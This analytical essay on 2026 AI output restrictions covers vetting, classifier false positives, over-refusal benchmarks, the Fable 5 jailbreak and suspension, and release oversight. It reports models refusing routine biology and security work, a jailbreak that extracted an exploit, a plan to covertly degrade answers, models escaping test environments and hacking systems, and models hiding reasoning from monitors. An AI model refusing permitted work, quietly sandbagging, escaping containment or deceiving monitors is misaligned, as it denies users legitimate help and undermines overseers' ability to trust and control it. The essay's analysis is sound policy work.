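Since August, Anthropic has also offered Mythos 5 inside tools that give users only a particular result, such as a suggested patch or a security alert. Users of these tools can't ask the model for an exploit, so Anthropic doesn't have to trust them as much. But a patch still shows where the flaw is, and a company offering such a tool needs to know that the user has a right to scan the code.

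Life scientists' purposes are harder to vet than security researchers'. Biomedical research organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, and a developer can check that a university or laboratory exists. But while the owner of a computer system can authorise an attack on it, research on a virus has no single owner to authorise it, and the nearest equivalent is perhaps a biosafety committee's approval. The people behind Anthropic's chikungunya case were working scientists, so they might have been given access if the developer had checked only their credentials.

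### How vetting can fail

Anthropic requires applicants for the two higher tiers to use phishing-resistant logins to guard against stolen accounts, and will extend this requirement to Defense Access on 15 December. It also limits how long access keys last. In one of the thefts in its September threat report, an attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks. A key that expired after seven days would have cut that to a week at most, unless the thief could also steal the replacement.

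Identity checks do not catch insiders, because insiders use their real identities. Anthropic asks for background checks on the higher tiers and limits the number of users, but applicants largely attest to their own security controls. If 200 organisations each had 75 approved users, and one user in 5,000 would sell or misuse their access, there would be three such people. With 300,000 approved users, there would be 60.

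The larger number is plausible, since Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. Admitting more defenders to a programme allows more repairs, but it also means that someone dishonest gets in sooner. The programme then has to rely more on monitoring and less on selection to prevent misuse than it did with only 50 partners.

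### Whether selective access favours large American firms

The 12 launch members of Glasswing were all American organisations, and most were very large companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security companies also had a commercial interest in access, since a smaller company without the model would have had trouble matching what CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both launch members, could offer customers.

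Anthropic replies that it chose partners by how many people depend on their software. When Mozilla fixes Firefox or Microsoft fixes Windows, a small clinic in another country benefits as soon as it installs the update. The June expansion added organisations from more than 15 countries, and individual researchers can now apply for the lowest tier.

The reply is fairly good for widely shared software, and a developer that had to choose 50 partners in April could not reasonably have started with small clinics. It is weaker elsewhere, because a regional hospital or a foreign water company also runs software that no Glasswing partner maintains, and needs help detecting intruders as well as patches. The wider group of countries joined only about a week before the public got Fable 5, a restricted version of the model, so its members had little time to use the model first. In July, after the US government's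 export controls, Quartz reported that Mythos 5 was still limited to a narrow set of American organisations.

Open-source maintainers complain instead that the programme sent them thousands of reports, while its largest members could assign paid staff to their own repairs. Paying people to write and review patches would help maintainers more than a fairer selection of members, and it would also speed up the slowest part of the defenders' work.

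## What restrictions cost legitimate users

Most people never get trusted access, so they use the public version of a model. Some who use it for legitimate work think its restrictions do more harm than good.

Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for reporting and handling software flaws, argues in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that restrictions slow security workers. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July, its new cyber classifier interrupted more ordinary programming. Moussouris responds, "Routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defense." Attackers can use open-weight or foreign models, so Moussouris sees the restriction as slowing only defenders. Moussouris compares it with American export controls of the 1990s, which led browsers to ship weak encryption that attackers could break. The comparison is imperfect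 because encryption mainly protects people, while a model that finds flaws also helps attackers.

Others object that the filters are crude. In launch week, Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team complained that Fable "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related" (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*). In the OpenAI user forum thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a user who works in biology is considering cancelling a subscription because the assistant "unpredictably refuses routine biology tasks". According to Understanding AI, critics also feared that Fable 5's limits on language-model development would hinder academics who test models or do research in the public interest.

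### Why most blocked requests are harmless

If harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier blocks 95 of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. It would block 9,999 harmless requests, and fewer than 1% of all blocked requests would be harmful.

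| Classifier | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful share of blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Catches every harmful request | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| Wrongly flags only 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| Wrongly flags only 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

Critics and the developer can both cite accurate figures, because over 99% of the blocks affect innocent people even though 99% of innocent requests get through. With so many blocks affecting innocent people, a developer shouldn't ban someone over a single flag.

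### What Fable 5's users lost

Anthropic's launch figure of fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions is an average across all users. Programmers and office workers rarely triggered the filter, but biologists triggered it constantly because Anthropic had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked.

Outside tests show that the restrictions affected some tasks much more than others. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering blocked questions as a fallback and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, saw fallbacks on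 about 8% of its tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, the model refused about 35%.

A small unsigned test from June, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5. The system blocked 43 of them, including all 15 in high-school biology, even one about natural selection in giraffes. It blocked 11 of 15 in virology and none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The results show that the filter wasn't separating coursework from dangerous research, but 15 questions per subject are too few to show that it was stricter on school biology than on virology.

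### The August revision

In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules to exempt more harmless uses, consulted internal and outside experts, and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. If that holds for real traffic, by August Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer at least that share of the biology requests it had been diverting two months earlier.

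The change mainly helped people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork, and doctors and nurses with clinical questions. Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

It is hard to tell whether the revision also let more dangerous requests through. A developer can reduce false positives by training a classifier to make finer distinctions, which doesn't necessarily let anything dangerous through. The developer can also raise the score at which the classifier blocks a request, but this lets through any harmful request that scores between the old threshold and the new one. Anthropic says the classifier got better at fine distinctions, but its diagram also shows the boundary moving closer to the dual-use requests.

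The only published evidence on this point is Anthropic's statement that it verified the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. "Generally" could mean 99% of the time or 90%. Anthropic's announcement gave no rate of missed dangerous requests, before or after the change, and no results from attempts to jailbreak the new version. Jailbreak results matter because, with a narrower safety margin, a small jailbreak might elicit dangerous content even if the classifier still caught every openly dangerous request.

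Anthropic's revision probably added little risk, since it lifted restrictions on questions such as what a user's blood test means, and few people could do harm with the answer. But outsiders have to take the low risk largely on trust.

Anthropic reported a similar improvement in cybersecurity in September. *Made with Fable 5.1* told users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Part of that drop came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws, so the figure doesn't show how much more accurate the classifier became.

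### Needless refusals by other developers' models

Other companies' models also refuse harmless work, though how often they do so varies widely. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 sets of three protein-design tasks and gave them to 19 models in May 2026. The tasks in each set differed only in the protein involved. The harmless version used an ordinary human protein, the dual-use version used a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled pathogen, and the third version was in between.

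| Model | Refused harmless tasks | Refused dual-use tasks | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 33.3% | 100% | 66.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 3.8% | 17.0% | 13.2 |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |
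| DeepSeek V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 0% | 1.3% | 1.3 |

The difference between a model's refusal rates on harmless and dual-use tasks measures how well it tells them apart. Refusals of harmless tasks more than doubled from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. Opus 4.6 already refused all the dual-use tasks, so on this test the extra strictness hindered biologists without improving safety.

DeepSeek V3.2 almost never got in the way of legitimate users, but it also refused almost no harmful requests. Weidener and colleagues gave it 15 requests with an openly harmful aim, five times each, and it refused only one of the 75 attempts. Grok 4.20 refused all 75 and was the best at distinguishing harmful requests from legitimate ones. Yet FAR.AI needed only $58 to find a universal jailbreak for a later Grok model, so a filter that rarely blocks legitimate users can still do little to stop someone determined to get around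 it.

It is also debatable whether a model should refuse every dual-use task in this test. The researchers framed the tasks as legitimate research, and a protein that binds to a toxin might help neutralise it. To handle this, SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* includes 149 prompts on dual-use research that a model should refuse for the general public but answer for verified researchers. It also includes 144 harmless prompts that a model should answer for everyone.

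LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* found a similar spread with tasks that 14 specialists wrote. Depending on the model, AI agents refused between 7% and 74% of 61 routine research tasks, and between 1% and 62% of 46 tasks built to imitate a threat. Models tended to refuse the legitimate tasks more often than the imitation threats.

The best data on real cybersecurity requests are for older models, from 2024. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, counting vague or watered-down answers as refusals. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing off ways to attack a system, and 34.3% for analysing malware. They refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission,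 against 11.6% of the others. Removing those statements from the same requests lowered the rate to 13.7%. A developer has good reason to ignore a claim it can't check, but these models seem to have treated the claim as suspicious.

### When blocking defensive work raises the risk

Campbell and colleagues add that a person can reword a refused request, but an automated defender may stop partway through responding to an intrusion. A false positive then leaves a system open to attack, which is worse than just wasting someone's time.

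The dispute over Amazon's findings in June was about work of this kind. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that the concern centred on "proofs of concept", programs that demonstrate a flaw. Security teams often use them to understand and fix flaws. Moussouris, who saw a copy of the findings, said the prompts were designed to support defensive work. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called the government's reaction absurd, since security flaws are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix.

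A block on the newest model hinders defenders little if Opus 4.8 can find the same flaws, as it could with those in Amazon's report. It hinders them most on flaws that only the newest model can find, which are also the flaws attackers most want. For those, a block helps only if attackers would otherwise have used the flaw before defenders fixed it.

Repair is the slow step in open-source software, so blocking searches for more flaws does little harm until the backlog of unpatched flaws shrinks. Blocking the writing or testing of patches does more harm because it slows repair further. Fable 5.1's rules partly do the opposite, since the model may look for flaws in source code, but requests for exploits, which defenders use to test patches, go to an Opus model. Being able to search does help a company that can fix its own code quickly.

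### What fallback and vetted access recover

A fallback model can make up for much of what users lose when a model wrongly refuses a request. In the Vals AI test, Opus 4.8 correctly answered more than a third of the GPQA questions after Fable 5 had refused them. But on Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 did alone and 17.6% on those where Opus 4.8 took over. The tasks in the two groups differed, so the fallback may not explain the whole gap.

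*Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that customers who used Fable 5 through the programming interface got a plain refusal unless they had switched fallback on. In June's exam-question test, a block appeared as an error that could halt a larger automated job.

Anthropic defends the broad launch filter by saying the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months. A biologist whose request went to Opus 4.8 was no worse off than before the launch, and everyone else had a better model. This is a good defense for a short period, but it gets weaker the longer professionals wait.

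Vetted access is meant to end that wait. OpenAI offers some institutions a less restricted service, and its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* concedes that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Anthropic promised biologists a programme within weeks of the June launch. By 1 September it had enrolled the first participants and still limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says life scientists can now apply for the latest model. Students and independent researchers may have trouble qualifying for any such programme, and Moussouris expects that most organisations that need security help will never qualify.

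### Weighing the two kinds of error

A developer can compare the two errors by asking whether a block prevents more harm, on average, than it causes. It should block a request when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance that the request is harmful, H is the average harm from answering a harmful one, and C is the average cost of blocking a harmless one. H has to allow for people who would fail anyway or get the same help elsewhere. In cybersecurity, C has to include attacks that succeed because a defender couldn't finish the job.

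Suppose each false positive costs $10 for the invented classifier described earlier, which made 95 correct blocks and 9,999 false positives. Suppose also that answering a harmful request about fraud causes an average loss of $300. Answering a harmful request about biology might have a one-in-a-million chance of causing an epidemic that costs $1 trillion, which makes the average loss $1 million.

| | Fraud | Biology |
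|---|---|---|
| Harm that 95 blocks prevent | $28,500 | $95 million |
| Cost of 9,999 false positives | $99,990 | $99,990 |
| Worth blocking? | No | Yes |

The same classifier, with the same errors, is not worth using against fraud but is well worth using against biological weapons. Anthropic's policy follows this reasoning. The company's Alexandra Sanderford told the New York Times that it accepts "some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution", according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. For fraud, a developer can rely more on monitoring and bans, because each loss is small and victims can sometimes get their money back.

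A good fallback changes the result for fraud. If it cuts the cost of a false positive to $2, the total cost falls to about $20,000, less than the harm prevented. But older models write scam messages well enough that the fallback would help the fraudster too, so the restriction would prevent less harm.

The one-in-a-million figure in the biology calculation is a guess, and the calculation would still favor blocking if the true chance were one in 900 million. A developer could defend almost any filter this way. One check is to apply the comparison to each group of requests instead of the whole filter. If blocking 5,000 more harmless questions catches one more harmful request, the extra blocks cost $50,000 and prevent $1 million of harm, so they are worthwhile. If those 5,000 questions are high-school coursework and blocking them catches no harmful requests, the size of a possible epidemic doesn't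 justify the blocks.

A false positive can also cost far more than $10. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom, and making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic uses both examples to explain why harmful and beneficial requests look alike, but they are also examples of work that a block might delay. In the invented case, the biology filter stops being worthwhile once the average false positive costs more than about $9,500. Blocking a student's question will never cost that much, but delaying an effective drug by a few months could cost millions. Professional researchers therefore have the best claim to an exception, even though their requests are the hardest to tell from dangerous ones.

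## How reliable developers' release decisions have been

Developers have to judge whether a model's restrictions are strong enough before the public has tried them. Counting the releases that led to no harm is a poor measure of how well they judge this. If, to use invented numbers, each release by a careless developer has a 5% chance of causing a serious incident and each release by a careful one has a 1% chance, then after ten releases the careless developer still has a 60% chance of a clean record, compared with 90% for the careful one. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of care. The careful developer also has a 10% chance of at least one incident over those ten releases, so a single incident doesn't prove carelessness.

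It is fairer to ask what the developer knew and did at the time. A reliable release decision meets four tests:

1. The developer had adequate evidence when it decided, from trials hard enough to expose a problem.
2. It followed the rule it had published beforehand.
3. If it made a mistake, someone found the mistake quickly and the developer corrected it.
4. People outside the company could check its evidence and reasoning.

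The same tests apply to a decision to delay a model or take one back.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. By Thursday, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past some of its cyber restrictions. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that the finding reached the government almost by accident. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they suggested telling Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, and also expressed concern about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a conflicting report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

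Accounts of Friday differ too. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat without giving details. An official said the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. At least five companies besides Amazon had called senior officials.

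Just after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter imposing export controls. Anthropic now needed government approval to give either model to any foreign national, including people living in the United States and its own employees. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. The US government had never used export controls to halt a commercial AI model that the public was already using.

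Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks were deadlocked by Tuesday. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after switching it off.

### What Amazon had found

Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular program and fix any flaws in it. Fable 5 identified several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. In its statement on the night of the suspension, Anthropic mentioned only that the model had identified minor, known flaws. It included the exploit in a fuller account on 30 June.

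Fable 5's safeguards failed in that its rules required them to block exploit writing, but the failure gave attackers little or nothing new. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit, including Haiku 4.5, one of its weakest.

Anthropic then trained the new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming more often. This gave the government the fix it wanted but made the model less useful to defenders, and several weaker models could still do what the fix prevented.

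### Who misjudged

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused officials' request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company was "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by fixing or pausing Fable. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a Politico report that officials thought Amazon's findings sufficiently proved a national security concern.

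Anthropic replied that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall such a widely used model. It had warned at launch that people would find such jailbreaks, and it argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases. A source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release and that the government had not objected.

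Outside security experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris told Axios that the response was "way out of line" with Amazon's report. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order (AsiaOne, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). About 100 security leaders asked the government to reverse the order, arguing that it took a tool away from defenders while China's Zhipu offered GLM-5.2 as a replacement (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*).

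These experts mainly addressed whether Amazon's finding was dangerous. Officials may have been more worried about what it implied. If one company could get past the safeguards within two days, someone else might soon find a worse method, and Anthropic itself had called the model behind those safeguards too dangerous for the public. That worry is reasonable, but it applied equally on 9 June, when the government let the release go ahead.

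The administration's distrust of Anthropic had also been growing for other reasons. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration was also in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, although Sacks denied any connection.

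If the Post's account is right, expanding the trusted-access list was probably a worse decision than releasing Fable 5. Trusted access depends on agreement about whom to trust, and Anthropic seems to have gone beyond what it had agreed to.

Anthropic had fairly good evidence for the release. It had commissioned thousands of hours of attacks on the safeguards, and Amazon's result was the kind of limited failure it had predicted. The gap was also corrected fairly quickly, taking about two days to find and about two weeks to fix.

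Anthropic did worse at setting a rule to follow. It had not published how serious a jailbreak had to be before it would pause a model, so Anthropic could call the finding minor and officials could call it a threat without either breaking a commitment. Outsiders could also check very little. Moussouris saw Amazon's report because Anthropic shared it, and the public learned the government testers' opinion of the safeguards from Anthropic's announcement.

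### The restriction Anthropic meant to hide

In the same week, Anthropic reversed another decision about Fable 5. It had disclosed on page 13 of the model's 319-page system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, that it would make the model less effective at helping people develop frontier language models, without telling them. Willison (2026) quotes the passage, which gives designing AI chips and systems for training models as examples of such work. Anthropic explained that recent models could speed up their own development, and that it didn't want to help the developers most willing to break its ban on using Claude to build competing models.

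Understanding AI reports that the researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling" and objected that a model that gets less intelligent without notice is itself misaligned. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, is quoted in Fortune (2026) arguing that if the aim is to slow down AI that improves itself, the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier development and let everyone else use it.

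The day after the launch, Anthropic announced that it would use the visible fallback instead. "We made the wrong tradeoff," the company told Wired, in a statement Willison reproduces. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

More testing would not have prevented this mistake, because Anthropic had misjudged what its customers would accept, not what its model could do. Outsiders spotted the problem within a day, but only because Anthropic had published its plan. Without that disclosure, users would have had great difficulty telling a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary bad one. Anthropic responded almost at once and gave up little, since it kept the restriction and only stopped hiding it.

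### The delays of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei disclosed several delays in an essay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, presents them as one, but they had different purposes:

| What Anthropic delayed | Why |
|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Its misuse classifiers fell short of the standard it thought more capable models needed |
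| Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | It wanted more testing, monitoring and controls |
| Pretraining (the first main stage of training) of its next model, by at least six weeks | It wanted to protect the model's files from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values |

The delay over classifiers is the one that bears on output restrictions. If Anthropic had a standard, tested its classifiers against it and delayed the release when they failed, then its internal check worked and kept inadequately protected models from the public. The delay is also useful evidence that the check can stop a release. If a company has never delayed a launch, outsiders would have trouble telling whether it is always well prepared or releases every model regardless of the test results.

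A less flattering reading is that Anthropic had let its safeguards fall behind its models and noticed only when launches were near. Events in the spring give this reading some support. Anthropic doubled its cyber safeguards staff only in the month before it launched Fable 5, and a week before the launch it still called the safeguards unfinished. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by November the company had moved dozens of technical staff from model development to safety work and was moving more than 100 others. Those moves may help, but Anthropic would have needed them less if its safeguards had kept pace with its models.

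Both readings can be right, because the check on release can work even when planning has failed. The check matters more than the planning for preventing misuse. But discovering problems late puts the check under a lot of pressure, because by then the company has a finished model, customers are waiting, and every week of delay has a visible cost.

It is hard to say how much this delay set Anthropic back. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead. Yet Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% after the announcement, so investors don't seem to have seen the delay as a serious loss. The six weeks and the 7% rise both concern the training delay. In the passage that Johnson quotes,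 Amodei doesn't say how long the pause over classifiers lasted.

Outsiders would need to know when Anthropic set the standard, what its classifiers scored, and how long before the planned launch it learned the score to tell which reading is closer to the truth. A standard written months earlier would suggest that the check worked, while one that took shape as the launch approached would suggest that Anthropic discovered the problem late, and would be easier to relax next time.

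Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz partly disagrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this sets it back in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't.

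### A judgement that is hard to correct

In November 2026 Anthropic also judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden, large increase in ability in advance.

Specialists build safety tests from tasks they already know to be dangerous, so the tests may miss a new dangerous ability that nobody thought to check for. A test also measures only what the testers got the model to do, and a well-funded group with months to work might get more out of it.

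Mistakes about this threshold are also unusually hard to correct. If a developer underestimates a model's hacking ability, someone may demonstrate the error within days, as Amazon tried to do. But the first sign that a developer has underestimated a model's help with a novel weapon might be an attack, and investigators might never learn that a model had contributed. Because developers can't rely mainly on quick correction here, they need strong evidence before release and outsiders who can examine it, including any details too dangerous to publish.

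### Decisions at OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta

OpenAI was more open than Anthropic about how its safeguards failed in testing. Before the general release of GPT-5.6 Sol, it reported that the UK institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing. It also said Sol did not cross OpenAI's risk threshold but might pose unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools. OpenAI published enough for readers to dispute its decision. Like Anthropic, it later said it had held back several models that weren't ready. Outsiders would need to know how far those models fell short of its standards to judge whether it caught the problems early or late.

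Developers have sometimes released models without first publishing a safety report. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card, a short summary of its tests and risks, about three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate system card, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August. A late report may show that the company tested thoroughly, but outsiders can't use it to object before the public gets the model. OpenAI's explanation also points to a larger problem, because developers can exempt a model from reporting by deciding that it isn't "frontier".

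Google's 13-day limit on access to Gemini 4 Argon is harder to assess. If Google found and fixed a safety problem during that time, the delay was a success. If it had always planned to open access in steps over two weeks, the delay isn't evidence of how Google responds to bad results.

xAI's decision to let X users edit photographs with Grok does badly on evidence. People had been using other tools to make fake nude images for years, so the danger was foreseeable, and a small trial would probably have revealed it. The company added its main restriction two weeks after the surge began. Outsiders could check this case better than most, but only because Grok posted the abusive images in public.

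Meta has released many of its Llama models with open weights, so it can't reverse a bad release even if someone finds the mistake quickly, while Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off in an evening. A developer should therefore need stronger evidence of safety before publishing a model's files than before releasing a model that stays on its own servers.

### Why a developer's own judgement tends to be favourable

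Developers choose the tests, the thresholds and what to publish, so even an honest company can drift towards reassuring answers. Suppose there are five reasonable tests for a dangerous ability, and a model near the threshold has a 30% chance of looking safe on each. If the results are independent, running all five tests instead of committing to one in advance raises the chance of at least one reassuring result from 30% to 83%. The developer can then find reasons to think the test that gave that result is the most realistic.

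Developers can also change the thresholds. Anthropic's website lists new versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, that took effect on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026, around the time of major launches. Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy of each revision, so anyone can see the changes, many of which may be harmless.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Anthropic replaced its promise to stop training models that crossed specific danger thresholds with promises to implement safeguards, publish evaluations and explain how it is handling the risks. The company argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on.

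*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay defending the new approach, argues that AI changes so fast that rigid promises can commit a company to things that don't help safety. It grants that people who want binding rules have reason to fear motivated reasoning. The argument for flexibility is fairly strong for the details of tests, which go out of date quickly, but weaker for what happens when a model fails one. If a company can rewrite its rule a few weeks before a launch, its compliance is poor evidence of restraint. One compromise would be to hold each model to the version of the policy in force when its training began and to publish a reason for every exception.

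Competition adds to the pressure on developers. Amodei says Anthropic tries to set an example that other companies will follow, which he calls a "Race to the Top", but admits that staying ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that this encourages rivals to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safety practices. He doubts that the better practices are worth the faster development, because he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate.

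### What employees say

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely, according to more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some employees think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees with direct knowledge said they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

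OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It also said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Johnson reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal test environments that summer and that some hacked into real systems, which supports Anthropic's point.

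The sources are anonymous, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Their main fear is losing control of a model, not customers misusing it. But they also say the most advanced models sometimes hide or misrepresent their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. This concern affects every release decision, because if a model behaves better when it seems to be under observation, a developer's tests will make it look safer than it is.

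Employees know about weak tests and ignored warnings long before outsiders do. Anthropic has a policy for staff to report breaches of its scaling policy, with protection against retaliation. Such reports can reveal that the company broke its rules, but the policy is less useful to an employee who thinks the rules themselves are too weak.

### Publishing results with and without safeguards

One remedy is for developers to run the same test on a model without safeguards, with safeguards, and with safeguards that skilled people are trying to bypass, and to publish all three results. The first result shows how much depends on the safeguards, and the other two show how well they work. OpenAI came close to this with Sol when it reported how its best jailbreak did on a set of hacking tasks with blocking off, with blocking on, and after further fixes.

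Anthropic's figure of over 99% for the new Fable 5 classifier is much less informative, because it covers one technique and doesn't show how the classifier does against variations on it. Anthropic's announcement also didn't include a rate for the extra false positives. If, to use invented numbers, a classifier raised blocking of a harmful technique from 60% to 99% and false positives from 2% to 6%, readers who saw only the 99% couldn't tell whether the change was worthwhile.

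Publishing better figures would greatly help outsiders check a developer's release decisions, and it would take the developer little extra work once it had run the tests. But the developer would still choose which tests to run and could stop publishing if the results got worse.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators with access like an employee's could see the results that a company leaves out. Anthropic has brought in evaluators from SecureBio, the consulting firm Accenture, and METR, which tests AI models. They could compare the company's public claims with its internal evidence and notice if staff changed a threshold after seeing a result. They could also settle the question about the November delay by finding out when the company set its standard for classifiers.

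How much embedded evaluators can achieve depends on the terms of their access. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish may have full access but be able to report little of what they find. One who can lose access after a critical report has a reason to soften their criticism. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators, along with rigorous testing by government agencies or by organisations they license. A legal requirement would help because evaluators' access would no longer depend on the company's permission, and it would also cover companies that don't volunteer.

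Amodei also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The proposal is mainly about the speed of AI research, but the wait would also give evaluators time to finish before the next decision.

### Review by the government

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up a review of the most advanced models. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), agencies must develop classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government confidential access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) says the order explicitly barred mandatory licensing.

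Ten days later, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration before release. A voluntary review had started to look compulsory, and one person familiar with the matter called it "a de-facto licensing regime".

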